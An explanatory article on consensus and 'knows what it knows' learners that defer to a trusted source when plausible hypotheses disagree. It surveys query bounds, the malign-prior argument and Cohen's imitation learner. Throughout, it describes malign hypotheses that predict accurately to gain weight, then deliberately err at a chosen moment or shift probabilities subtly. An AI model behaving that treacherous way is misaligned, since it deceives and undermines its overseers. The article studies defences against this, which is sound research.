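# Consensus and knows-what-it-knows learners: deferring when plausible hypotheses disagree

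## Predicting with many hypotheses, and what goes wrong when one is malign

A consensus learner is a learning algorithm that considers many hypotheses, answers only when all the plausible ones agree, and otherwise asks a human or another trusted source. Computer scientists have studied one version of the design since 2008 under the name "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, which scores a learner by how often it says "don't know". AI safety researchers took up the design because they feared that one of the hypotheses might predict well in order to gain weight with the learner, then err on purpose at a chosen moment. Such a hypothesis is called malign, or sometimes a treacherous model, mesa-optimizer or daemon. An ordinary learner would output the planned error, but a consensus learner should ask one extra question instead.

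### Weights, data and the true hypothesis

A hypothesis here is a candidate rule or program for predicting what comes next in a stream of data, or what a person would do next. Before any data arrive, the learner gives each hypothesis a prior weight, its share of the learner's belief. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it assigned to the observed data. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by the likelihood, then divides by the sum of these products to get posterior weights that add up to one. A hypothesis that gave probability zero to something that then happened has weight zero from then on.

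In Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction, the hypothesis class includes in effect every computer program that generates data, and shorter programs get more prior weight. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) follows the usual rule that a hypothesis whose shortest description takes K bits gets weight 2^−K, so each additional bit halves the weight. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but theorists use it as a model of a learner with a very broad hypothesis class.

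Most guarantees in this field rest on realizability, the assumption that the true rule is among the learner's hypotheses with positive prior weight. Marcus Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, assumes that the true source is unknown but belongs to a known class. Without realizability, Bayes' rule still moves weight towards the hypotheses that fit best, but even those may predict badly. The consensus rule doesn't protect against this either, because if all the remaining hypotheses make the same wrong prediction, the learner gives that answer without a query.

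### Two usual ways to answer

Given posterior weights, a learner can follow the single best hypothesis, the one with the largest product of prior and likelihood, or it can use the mixture, which averages the predictions of all hypotheses in proportion to their weights. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) illustrates the mixture with a card game. Each hand the opponent may hold is a hypothesis, and the player's chance of winning is the average of the chances against each hand, weighted by how probable that hand is.

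The mixture's total log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened) exceeds the true hypothesis's by at most ln(1/w), where w is the true hypothesis's prior weight, however long the run of data. Every term in the average is non-negative, so the mixture's probability for the run is at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis gives it, and taking logarithms gives the bound. Jan Poland and Marcus Hutter (2004), in *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*, cite the same bound for the mixture's total expected squared error, and note that the single best hypothesis converges exponentially more slowly.

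Suppose every hypothesis is a deterministic rule and the true one has prior weight 2^−20, about one in a million. A learner that follows the single highest-weight hypothesis can err each time a wrong one leads, and each error may eliminate only that hypothesis. Up to about a million wrong hypotheses could lead before the true one does, so the learner could err about a million times. A learner that follows the weighted majority errs only when hypotheses holding at least half the remaining weight predict wrongly. Each error eliminates all of those hypotheses, so this learner errs at most 20 times.

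Both figures count errors. Neither limits when an error comes or how much harm it does, and a malign hypothesis may need only one.

### A worked example

Three hypotheses predict a stream of binary digits, one digit per round. The malign one starts with weight 0.6, the true one with 0.3, and a harmless but slightly wrong one with 0.1. For 100 rounds, all three predict the same digits, and the predictions are correct. Each hypothesis has likelihood 1, so the weights don't change, and they wouldn't change after a million such rounds either. Past accuracy can't distinguish hypotheses that have made the same predictions so far.

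In round 101 the malign hypothesis predicts 1 and the other two predict 0. The correct answer is 0.

| Hypothesis | Weight after round 100 | Prediction in round 101 | Weight after the answer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malign | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| True | 0.3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The malign hypothesis is the single best one, so a learner that follows the best hypothesis outputs 1, which is wrong. The mixture gives 1 a probability of 0.6, so a learner that samples from it errs with that probability, and one that outputs the more likely digit is certain to err. The true answer then eliminates the malign hypothesis, but if the output in round 101 moved money or launched something, that has already happened.

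The mixture's guarantee held throughout. Its log loss in round 101 is −ln 0.4, about 0.92, and the guarantee limits its total log loss over all rounds to ln(1/0.3), about 1.20. The remaining 0.29 is exactly what it would lose if the third hypothesis erred in some later round.

Under the consensus rule, the learner finds that its plausible hypotheses disagree, so it makes a query, which means it gets the answer from the trusted source instead of giving its own. The source answers 0, the malign hypothesis's weight drops to zero, and the learner outputs no wrong answer. The learner would make the same query whatever the weights were, even if the malign hypothesis held 0.999, as long as it still counted the true hypothesis as plausible. With deterministic hypotheses, "plausible" can simply mean "never yet contradicted".

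### Why anyone expects malign hypotheses

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2016 that a prior over all programs is malign, and Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) laid out the argument step by step. The prior penalizes a program's length but not its running time, so a short program can simulate an entire universe. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under a few fixed rules. The rules, a starting pattern and an instruction for reading off a stream of bits might take about 16 bytes in all, and Xu suggests 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe in which intelligent life evolves. If the data is what a certain person types, a benign program that simulates our own universe must also pick out that person's typing, and the instruction for doing so may be long. Reasoners in some simpler universe could therefore be part of a comparatively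 short description of the same data.

Such reasoners might work out that their universe has simple laws, and hence that anyone predicting with this prior gives its program weight. If they care about what happens elsewhere, they have a motive to shape the program's output. They would first match the data that some distant predictor sees, so that the program gains posterior weight. Then, when an important decision depends on the forecast, they would output bits that differ from the data. Xu guesses that they would care about only one universe in a million to one in a billion, and could concentrate their predictive effort there by the same factor. One objection is that a program which predicts well and then switches must be longer than one which only predicts well. Xu replies that the switch adds no length, because it follows from what the inhabitants decide and isn't written into the program.

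Almost every step of this argument is in dispute. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), by the blogger nostalgebraist, objects that the prior is uncomputable, so reasoners inside a program cannot strictly use it themselves or simulate anyone who does. Cole Wyeth, a long-time sceptic, partly accepted the argument in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Solomonoff induction does not start by assuming that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. Its own vantage point would therefore be improbable under its prior, and a hypothesis about simulators might explain that vantage point with little added complexity. Wyeth still lists demanding conditions for the simulators' universe, which must be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early, supply a great deal of computation, and produce inhabitants who care about influencing other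 universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign "in practice".

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who want to build an AI that only predicts, answer on different grounds in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). A theory with a hidden agenda is longer, and ten extra bits cut its prior weight by a factor of 1,024. Plotting also uses computation that the system needs for accurate prediction, so the theory fits the data worse. Xu's reply weakens the first argument, because the length penalty applies to an agenda added to a finished theory and has much less force against one that grows out of short rules. The second argument is stronger for any real system, which has a fixed amount of computation. Bengio's group says that the threat needs more research, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that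 sustained harm would require a coordinated pattern of errors that training is unlikely to produce.

The worry about malign hypotheses may not depend much on Solomonoff induction, which nobody can run. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi drops it and imagines a superintelligent forecaster that concludes it is probably inside a simulation set up to sway forecasters like itself. Matolcsi grants that probably none of this matters in the real world in the intermediate term.

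Deferral has the advantage of not requiring us to settle this dispute first, because the consensus rule treats a hypothesis that errs by chance the same as one that errs by design.

### How deferral came to be the proposed answer

The early proposals addressed ambiguous training data, not malign hypotheses. They started from an old fable about a neural network trained to detect tanks in photographs. All the pictures with tanks were taken on sunny days and all the pictures without them on cloudy days, so the network learned to tell bright from dim. Eliezer Yudkowsky called the general problem "ambiguous inductions" on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The undated Arbital page *Identifying ambiguous inductions* proposes building a system that detects when more than one plausible hypothesis fits the training examples and asks the user to choose.

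This differs from the familiar task of learning a boundary with as few questions as possible. A learner doing that task, having settled on brightness, might show the user random pixel patterns at middling levels of light. The user, with no idea what is going on, would label them all "not tanks", and the learner would refine the wrong concept by concluding that only very sunny pictures count as tanks. The goal on the Arbital page is for the rival concept to come up at all. One suggestion there is to block the concept already learned and see whether the system can then learn a substantially different one from the same data.

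In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the 2016 agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch turned the idea into a research problem. They call it inductive ambiguity identification, a name from a 2014 agenda by Soares and Fallenstein. They ask for robust techniques that detect the ambiguity automatically and query the user "only when necessary", and they want the system to make zero significant mistakes after a certain period. That rules out methods that promise to be right 95% of the time, because a single error could be highly undesirable. It also rules out most of active learning, the field that studies which examples a learner should ask a person to label, because its results usually assume either a very simple class of hypotheses or test data that resemble the training data.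 They single out KWIK learning as a framework that avoids the assumption about test data. A KWIK learner that still considers both "tank type" and "brightness" plausible would ask when shown a US tank on a bright day. They also note that KWIK learning requires realizability and so far has efficient algorithms only for simple classes.

The link to malign hypotheses came through a post by Taylor, *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, from mid-2017 at the latest. Taylor imagines that people use a universal predictor to forecast what a human in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year, and asks how to stop reasoners elsewhere, such as aliens, from controlling the forecast. The post considers several repairs to the predictor, all meant to give it a prior in which malign hypotheses never dominate. One is to let the predictor take account of its own place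 in the physical world, but aliens could then run so many copies of it that most receive data the aliens chose. Another is to give more weight to predictors whose decisions matter more, which requires knowing what matters before doing any induction. Taylor does not expect a penalty on running time to suffice, since a program could reason about the aliens in the abstract without simulating them.

Deferral appears only in the comments below the post. One commenter splits the problem into two tiers. The first is to bring the true hypothesis's posterior weight into the same range as that of the malicious ones, and the second is to act well while both still have substantial weight. On the second tier, the commenter notes that malicious hypotheses can do harm only if they disagree with the true one somewhere. Whenever the learner observes the human at a point of disagreement, the malicious hypotheses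 lose weight, so the disagreement cannot continue indefinitely. Attackers would delay disagreeing until late, so 100 rounds of passive observation without disagreement are no defence. A reply compares the second tier to KWIK learning.

### What the design has to answer for

In the worked example, one query eliminated one malign hypothesis. A broad class may contain a great many, each departing from the truth in its own round, and each could force its own query. The number of queries the learner needs depends on the malign-to-true ratio, which is the combined prior weight of the malign hypotheses divided by the prior weight of the true one. The learner can save queries by ignoring hypotheses of low weight, but the true one may be among them. According to a comment under Xu's essay, a system that stops at every slight conflict will stop constantly, while one that tolerates some conflict will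 be misled by the malign hypotheses if they are far more probable than the truth.

Asking the user may also be unsafe. The Arbital page warns that this raises all the standard worries about user queries. A query takes time, which the learner may not have. It also reaches a person, and a malign hypothesis that cannot dictate the answer can still influence when the question is asked. Most importantly, the learner treats the reply as true. If the trusted source had said 1 in round 101, by mistake or under pressure, the learner would have eliminated the true hypothesis and the harmless one, and kept the malign one.

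## Learners that never guess: the knows-what-it-knows model and its query counts

A learner that asks whenever its hypotheses disagree is useful only if there is a limit on how often it asks. The framework for proving such limits came from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) noticed that several efficient algorithms in that field separated the situations whose outcomes the agent could already predict accurately from those it couldn't. They defined this step as a learning problem in its own right.

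"Knows What It Knows: A Framework for Self-Aware Learning" opens with the example of a small road network. An agent repeatedly travels from a start to a goal by one of three routes. Each stretch of road has three known numbers, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, with weights the agent doesn't know. The true weights are 1, 2 and 0, which make the top route cheapest at 12 and the middle one cost 13. On its first trip the agent takes the middle route and sees that a stretch marked [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one marked [1, 0, 0] costs 1. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 also fit these costs perfectly but put both other routes at 14, so an agent that relies on a single best-fitting set of weights will keep taking the middle route.

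A KWIK learner instead predicts a cost only when all the weights that fit the data agree on it. Under any such weights, a stretch marked [0, 1, 1] must cost 3 − 1 = 2, so the bottom route must cost 14. The observations so far don't determine the cost of [0, 0, 1], which lies on the top route, so the learner reports "don't know" there. The agent tries the top route, and one observation determines all the weights.

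In reinforcement learning, "don't know" is a reason for the agent to explore. A learner that guards against malign hypotheses must instead defer to the trusted source for that round. The same counting argument applies to both uses, because the learner observes the true output each time it says "don't know".

### The order of play

Before a run starts, the learner and the environment both know the hypothesis class H, an accuracy parameter ε and a failure parameter δ. The environment picks the true hypothesis from H, so realizability holds by definition. Then they repeat these steps:

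1. The environment picks an input and shows it to the learner.
2. The learner outputs either a prediction or the symbol ⊥, which means "I don't know".
3. A prediction must lie within ε of the true output. A single prediction outside that margin makes the whole run a failure.
4. After a ⊥, the learner observes the true output, possibly with noise. After a prediction it observes nothing.

A learner meets the KWIK standard if the probability of a failed run is at most δ and the number of ⊥ outputs never exceeds a query bound B(ε, δ). Ideally B is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe the size of H. A proved bound holds even if an adversary chooses the true hypothesis and every input.

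The definition also requires the query bound to hold when the true rule lies outside H, although predictions need not be accurate in that case. A KWIK learner with the wrong hypothesis class therefore still stops asking within the bound, but its predictions can be wrong.

Two older models differ from KWIK in when the learner sees true outputs and in what they count. Leslie Valiant introduced PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning in 1984, and Nick Littlestone introduced the mistake-bound model a few years later.

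| Model | Who picks the inputs | When the learner sees the true output | What the guarantee limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC | A fixed probability distribution | During an initial batch of inputs | Inaccuracy after that batch |
| Mistake bound | An adversary | After each mistake | Total number of mistakes |
| KWIK | An adversary | After each "don't know" | Total number of "don't know" outputs, with no mistakes allowed |

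Any KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner if it guesses wherever it would have said "don't know", and its query bound then limits its mistakes. But a KWIK learner can need exponentially more queries than a mistake-bound learner makes mistakes. Suppose there are n features and the answer is "yes" exactly when all the features in some unknown subset are present. A mistake-bound learner can guess "no" when uncertain and make at most n + 1 mistakes. Li and colleagues note that a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) queries. For 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million queries.

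*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats KWIK as the special case in which a wrong prediction incurs infinite loss and an abstention incurs a finite loss, provided that the learner sees the label in every round.

### Enumeration, and why it stops asking

The simplest general KWIK learner is the enumeration algorithm, the plainest form of the consensus rule. It works for any finite class of deterministic hypotheses when the observed outputs are noise-free. The learner keeps a version space, the set of hypotheses that no observation has contradicted. If all of these hypotheses predict the same output for an input, the learner gives that output. Otherwise it returns ⊥, sees the true output, and discards every hypothesis that predicted something else.

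The learner makes at most |H| − 1 queries, where |H| is the number of hypotheses at the start. It queries only when at least two surviving hypotheses predict different outputs. The true output can match only one of those predictions, so each query eliminates at least one hypothesis. The true hypothesis always survives because no true output contradicts it. After |H| − 1 queries, only the true hypothesis can remain, so the learner never queries again. When the learner makes a prediction, all the surviving hypotheses agree, including the true one, so the prediction is always correct and both ε and δ can be zero.

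Li and colleagues illustrate the gain with the example of a bar. Among its n regular patrons, one is an instigator, who starts a fight whenever he is there without a certain other patron, the peacemaker. The owner wants to predict whether a given group will fight. A learner that memorizes the outcome for each group may have to ask about all 2^n groups, more than a million for 20 patrons. The hypotheses are the n(n − 1) possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so enumeration needs at most n(n − 1) − 1 queries, or 379 for 20 patrons.

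The bound of |H| − 1 queries is a worst case. If the surviving hypotheses split evenly at each query, a million would shrink to one in about 20 queries. But *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) gives a condition under which no learner can beat |H| − 1: every group of two or more hypotheses must have some input on which exactly one of them disagrees with the rest. Cut-off rules such as "yes up to a, no beyond it" satisfy the condition, because the environment can always choose an input that separates the highest remaining cut-off from the others.

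A learner may need only a few queries even when the hypothesis class is infinite. Suppose the true output is the distance from the input, a point in the plane, to some unknown point. Three queries are enough. The first places the unknown point on a circle around the input, and the second usually narrows it to the two points where two circles cross. Both points are equally far from any input on the line through the first two inputs, so the learner can already answer correctly there. Any input off that line triggers the third query, which identifies the unknown point. The query count depends on how quickly observations identify the correct hypothesis. For the infinite class of all computer programs, this can take arbitrarily long, because programs can agree on any number of inputs before they differ.

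### Noisy observations

With noise, a single observation no longer refutes a hypothesis. The simplest noisy problem is to learn the probability that a biased coin lands heads. If the learner could observe the probability itself, one query would do, but it sees only heads or tails. It says ⊥ until it has enough tosses, then reports their average from then on. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value, gives a query bound of

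B(ε, δ) = (1/(2ε²)) · ln(2/δ).

For an accuracy of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, that comes to 185 tosses. An accuracy of 0.01 takes about 18,400.

Noise raises the query count more steeply for linear functions, like the road costs above. Without noise, a learner needs at most d queries to learn a weighted sum of d numbers, because it only has to query inputs that are not linear combinations of earlier ones. With noisy outputs, the bound that Li and colleagues report grows like d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors, so ten times the accuracy raises the bound roughly ten-thousandfold. They left open whether there is a general way to make a noise-free KWIK learner tolerate noise.

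*Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) proves that a Bayesian mixture can be used to build a KWIK learner for a finite class of probabilistic hypotheses. The learner gives each of the K hypotheses a prior weight of 1/K and estimates in each round how far the mixture's prediction might be from the true distribution. If the estimate is at most ε, the learner outputs the mixture's prediction. Otherwise it outputs ⊥.

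### Building larger learners from small ones

Most of the KWIK framework's practical value comes from how easily its learners combine. Suppose there are k classes, the true rule belongs to one of them, and class i has a KWIK learner that returns ⊥ at most Bᵢ times. The union algorithm runs all k learners on each input. If any learner returns ⊥, or if two make different predictions, the combined learner returns ⊥, passes the true output to the learners that returned ⊥, and removes any that predicted wrongly. The first case happens at most B₁ + … + B_k times. The second happens at most k − 1 times, because each disagreement removes at least one learner. The combined learner therefore returns ⊥ at most k − 1 + B₁ + … + B_k times.

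Suppose the output is either the distance from x to an unknown point on a line or a straight-line function of x, with one learner for each class. Each learner needs two queries. The environment shows x = 2, whose true output is 2, and then x = 8, whose true output is 4. Both learners are now confident. The distance learner has found that the unknown point is 4, which is 2 away from 2 and 4 away from 8, and the straight-line learner has found the line y = x/3 + 4/3. At x = 1 they predict 3 and 5/3, so the combined learner queries, receives 3, and discards the straight-line learner. As in the earlier example of the malign hypothesis, two rules that fit all the previous data disagreed on a new input, and one more query resolved the disagreement.

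Learners can also be combined by giving each one a different kind of input or a different component of the output. The combined query bound is then the sum of the individual bounds, with the failure allowance δ divided among the learners. For example, an agent in an environment with n states and m actions has about n²m transition probabilities to learn. Using one coin learner for each gives a bound on the order of (n²m/ε²) · ln(nm/δ).

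The noisy version of the union algorithm can need far more disagreements to rule out a learner. When two learners disagree about a probability, one toss isn't enough to determine which is wrong, so the algorithm adds up each learner's squared error over the rounds in which they disagree by more than ε. It drops the worse one only after enough such rounds. For two learners, the proven limit is (8/ε²) · ln(3/δ) disagreements, which is about 3,300 at an accuracy ε of 0.1 and a failure probability δ of 5%, compared with one disagreement when there is no noise.

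It is hard to prove that a class is KWIK-learnable if it is more complicated than a small finite set of experts or a class of linear predictors, according to *reliable prediction*, an undated wiki page on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research.

### One "yes" each

The case that requires the most queries is also one of the simplest. There are N inputs and N hypotheses, and each hypothesis assigns "yes" to a different input and "no" to all the others. The environment shows the inputs one at a time.

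A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can answer "no" every time until it is wrong. That one mistake reveals the input where the answer is "yes", which identifies the true hypothesis. A KWIK learner cannot answer "no" to the first input, because one surviving hypothesis predicts "yes" there. It queries, learns that the answer is "no", and eliminates only that hypothesis. The same happens with each new input, so if the environment presents the "yes" input last, the learner makes N − 1 queries. In Sayedi and colleagues' version, the inputs are strings of n binary digits, so N is 2^n.

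Forbidding that single mistake leads to many queries because the two models count different things. Each "no" rules out only one of the remaining hypotheses, while a "yes" rules out all the others. The guessing learner is scored only on mistakes, so it can guess "no" until the one "yes" proves it wrong. The KWIK learner is scored on every query, including those answered "no". With a thousand equally likely hypotheses, a first guess of "no" would be right 99.9% of the time, but the KWIK learner must still defer because one plausible hypothesis predicts "yes".

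Malign hypotheses fit this pattern closely. If the true rule is "no" everywhere, and each of N malign hypotheses copies it except at one input, different for each, then the environment can force N queries. Because the true answer is always "no", a "yes" never ends the process early.

A teacher who chooses the examples can sometimes shorten the search. *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, by Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, describes a combination lock with n binary settings. An agent on its own might try 2^n combinations, while a teacher who opens the lock once shows the agent everything it needs. A KWIK learner's source, by contrast, only answers about the inputs that come up. But a demonstration helps only if a single example can identify the true rule. No example can do this for the N malign hypotheses above, since any demonstration of normal behaviour is consistent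 with all but one of them.

### Buying fewer queries with a few mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues studied the case between the two extremes, where the learner may make up to k mistakes and tries to say "don't know" as rarely as possible. Their learner sees the true output in every round, whether or not it makes a prediction. This makes no difference to the enumeration learner, which predicts only when all its surviving hypotheses agree and is always right when it does, but a learner that guesses needs the true output to find out when it was wrong.

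When k = 1, the learner may make one mistake. For each input, it splits the surviving hypotheses into those that predict "yes" and those that predict "no". If the smaller group has at least √|H| members, the learner says "don't know", and otherwise it answers with the larger group. Each query removes at least √|H| hypotheses, whichever group is wrong, so there are at most √|H| queries before the first mistake. A mistake means the smaller group was right, which leaves fewer than √|H| hypotheses, and the learner finishes by enumeration with at most √|H| further queries. The total is at most 2√|H|, and adjusting the threshold during the run lowers this bound to about √(2|H|).

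For larger k, the learner starts with the threshold |H|^(k/(k+1)) and lowers it after each mistake. The same argument, repeated k times, gives at most

(k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1))

"don't know" answers. Once k reaches the base-2 logarithm of |H|, the learner can follow the majority and never query at all.

The problem is related to an old puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, you have to test the floors in order, but with two you can skip floors until the first egg breaks and then use the second on the floors you skipped. A broken egg corresponds to a mistake, the number of floors to |H|, and k allowed mistakes to k + 1 eggs.

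Li and colleagues had also left open whether some single "dimension" of a hypothesis class determines its query bound. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, found one for yes-or-no predictions. It is the largest combined number of mistakes and "don't know" answers that an adversary can force on a learner allowed k mistakes. Their algorithm does as well as any deterministic learner can by working out, for each disputed input, the worst outcome that could follow from "yes", "no" and "don't know", and choosing the answer whose worst outcome is least bad.

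For finite classes, Zhang and Chaudhuri show that the dimension is at most the largest t for which the number of ways to choose k + 1 or fewer items from t is no more than |H|. Cut-off rules reach this bound exactly. The table below gives the numbers for a million hypotheses, with the enumeration bound in the first row.

| Mistakes allowed | Bound of (k + 1) · N^(1/(k+1)) on "don't know" answers | Exact worst case, mistakes included |
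|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 300 | 181 |
| 3 | 126 | 70 |
| 5 | 60 | 31 |

Allowing the first mistake saves by far the most queries, and the saving can be even larger when there are infinitely many inputs. For example, if all the rules in a class share a default answer and each differs from it on at most one input, a learner that may never err can need an unlimited number of queries, while a learner allowed one mistake has at most one round in which it errs or queries.

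Zhang and Chaudhuri have in mind fraud detection and medical diagnosis, where a human looks at the cases the system passes on and a few errors are tolerable. The consensus learner is meant to prevent a single intolerable error by a malign hypothesis. A learner that is allowed some mistakes saves queries by answering when only a few hypotheses dissent, but the true hypothesis may be among them. If most of the surviving hypotheses are malign and all err on the same input, this learner outputs their error, whereas the consensus rule makes one query and eliminates them all. If the malign hypotheses each err on a different input, the consensus rule needs many queries, while a majority vote overrules each of them without asking.

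Knowing the structure of a class can reduce the number of queries needed to avoid mistakes. Sayedi and colleagues consider rules over n features that output "yes" when at least one of an unknown set of relevant features is present. Their learner queries when exactly one feature of unknown status is present, since the answer shows whether that feature is relevant. When two or more are present, it guesses "yes". If that is wrong, all of them must be irrelevant, so each mistake settles the status of at least two features. A learner that makes M mistakes therefore makes at most n − 2M queries, and M is at most n/2. A learner that cannot say "don't know" may make n mistakes.

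### When only some inputs are hostile

Some classes attain the |H| − 1 bound, so it cannot be lowered in general. Since 2023, a group of papers has instead dropped the assumption that an adversary picks every input. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) studies a stream in which some inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution and an adversary inserts others. The labels are always true, but the learner never finds out which inputs the adversary planted. Mistakes count in every round, but a "don't know" counts only when the input came from the distribution, so the learner can say "don't know" to any number of planted inputs without penalty.

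For cut-off rules, the plain consensus rule never errs, and it queries only when an input falls in the gap between the highest known "yes" and the lowest known "no". After n random inputs, the chance that the next one lands in the gap is on the order of 1/n, so the number of queries that count grows with the logarithm of the number of ordinary inputs. An adversary can keep planting inputs in the gap, but each one narrows it.

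The consensus rule still fails on the class whose hypotheses each label exactly one input "yes". If the random inputs come from a very large set, nearly every one is new, and some surviving hypothesis labels it "yes", so the learner asks nearly every time. The general results in this line of work therefore allow a few mistakes. They depend on the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. It can be small even if the class is infinite, and for this class it is 1.

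Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) give the sharpest results so far in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*. When the distribution of ordinary inputs is known, their learner makes at most d · ln(1 + T)/ln(4/3) mistakes over T rounds and, in expectation, says "don't know" on at most two ordinary inputs. For d = 1 and a million rounds, the limit is 48 mistakes. The 2023 paper gave a bound that grew with d² and conjectured that it could be improved to grow with d.

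The method is similar to that of Sayedi and colleagues. The learner computes a number that measures how much the surviving hypotheses can still differ on random inputs. For each new input, it computes what this number would become if the answer were "yes" and if it were "no". If both results are large, it says "don't know". Otherwise, it predicts the answer that gives the larger result, so every mistake shrinks the number by a constant factor. The number starts below (1 + T)^d and never drops below 1, which limits how many mistakes the learner can make.

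If the learner doesn't know the distribution, the guarantees are much weaker. Against an adversary who fixes the planted inputs in advance, Blanchard and colleagues can keep mistakes over T rounds to the order of T^α and wasted queries to the order of d · T^(1−α), for any 0 ≤ α < 1. For d = 1 and a million rounds, α = 1/2 gives roughly a thousand of each. They also prove that for some classes no learner does better. For these classes, at α = 0, a learner that keeps its expected mistakes below a certain constant must query on a constant fraction of ordinary inputs.

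The motivating example is a processor that guesses which way a program will branch and starts work early, where a wrong guess wastes a little computation. But 48 mistakes in a million rounds is too many for a learner that must never make one. For that learner, the useful result from this line of work is the narrower one about cut-off rules, which can be learned with no mistakes and few queries.

### When no hypothesis is exactly right

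The results so far assume that the class contains the true rule. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, drop that assumption and let the class miss the true rule by some nonzero error. An efficient learner in this new sense still yields an efficient reinforcement-learning agent, but learning can be substantially slower than in the standard framework, even for simple problems. The enumeration proof suggests why. It discards a hypothesis at the first mismatch, but if the best available hypothesis is itself slightly off, a small mismatch is no longer enough to rule a hypothesis out. Poor hypotheses then remain longer, and the learner keeps making queries when they disagree.

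Zhang and Chaudhuri obtain a harsher result for yes-or-no predictions, assuming that the true labels match some hypothesis in the class on all but at most l inputs. If the learner is allowed fewer than l mistakes, no finite number of queries is guaranteed to be enough, even if the class contains only one hypothesis. An adversary can keep showing new inputs. If the learner says "don't know", the true label agrees with the hypothesis, and if the learner predicts what the hypothesis predicts, the input is an exception. The learner can risk only a few predictions, so it has to keep asking.

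A learner allowed no mistakes has no finite bound on costly rounds once there can be even one exception. If it is allowed k mistakes and there are at most l exceptions, with k at least l, the number of costly rounds is at most e(k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1−l)), where |H| is the number of hypotheses and e is about 2.718. For a million hypotheses and one exception, the bound is about 5.4 million rounds with one mistake allowed and about 8,200 with two.

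People sometimes depart from what they usually do in a given situation, so a learner that discards every hypothesis a person contradicts would soon have none left. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) addresses this problem for cut-off rules whose labels are sometimes flipped at random. Its learner still answers only where the surviving hypotheses agree, but it removes a hypothesis only after many mistakes. Removing hypotheses too readily can discard the true one, while removing them too slowly keeps the region of disagreement wide and the queries frequent.

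## Handling randomness: an imitator that acts only on shared probability

The enumeration learner discards a hypothesis at its first wrong prediction, which doesn't suit people who act partly at random. A driver who usually takes the main road sometimes takes the side street, unpredictably. A sensible hypothesis gives probabilities, say 0.8 for the main road and 0.2 for the side street, and neither choice contradicts it. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) note that randomness makes learning by elimination impossible, and they designed an imitator that doesn't rely on elimination.

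When the demonstrator acts randomly, hypotheses can also agree on the most likely action but disagree on its probability. Suppose three hypotheses put the probability that the driver takes the main road at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. A learner that checks only whether they agree on the most likely action would take the main road every day and never query, even though the driver takes the side street on 10% to 40% of days. If the only petrol station is on the side street, the learner's car would eventually run out of fuel.

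The hypotheses therefore have to agree on the probabilities. Michael Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), which announced the paper, describes the method as asking for help "when plausible stochastic models disagree about probabilities". In the comments, Paul Christiano pointed out that when human behavior is random, treachery can consist of small shifts in probability. No single action would expose a malign hypothesis that made such shifts.

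### The setting

In each round, either the imitator or the demonstrator (imitation learning's term for the trusted source) picks one of a finite set of actions, and the world returns an observation. Each hypothesis gives every action a probability, which can depend on everything that has happened so far. Cohen and colleagues assume realizability, but they allow an infinite class of hypotheses if its members can be listed one by one. The imitator predicts only what the demonstrator would do, so it needs no hypotheses about the world.

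The imitator acts in a single run that never restarts. Earlier theory of imitation assumed repeated episodes, which Cohen and colleagues compare to giving a driving agent a new car after every crash. The imitator starts with no data and learns as it goes, so its queries take the place of a training phase.

### Updating only on the demonstrator's actions

At the start of each round the imitator computes a posterior weight for every hypothesis π:

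w(π | history) ∝ w(π) · ∏ π(aₖ | history before round k).

Here w(π) is the prior weight, aₖ is the action in round k and ∝ means "proportional to". This is Bayes' rule, except that the product includes only the rounds in which the demonstrator acted.

Suppose the three hypotheses about the driver start with equal weight, the imitator queries, and the driver takes the side street. The hypotheses gave this probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, so their weights become 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. One trip shifts a good deal of weight but rules out none of the hypotheses. If the driver actually takes the main road 90% of the time, the imitator needs to observe about 20 trips, on average, before the 0.6 hypothesis is a hundred times less credible than the 0.9 one, and about 125 before the same is true of the 0.8 hypothesis.

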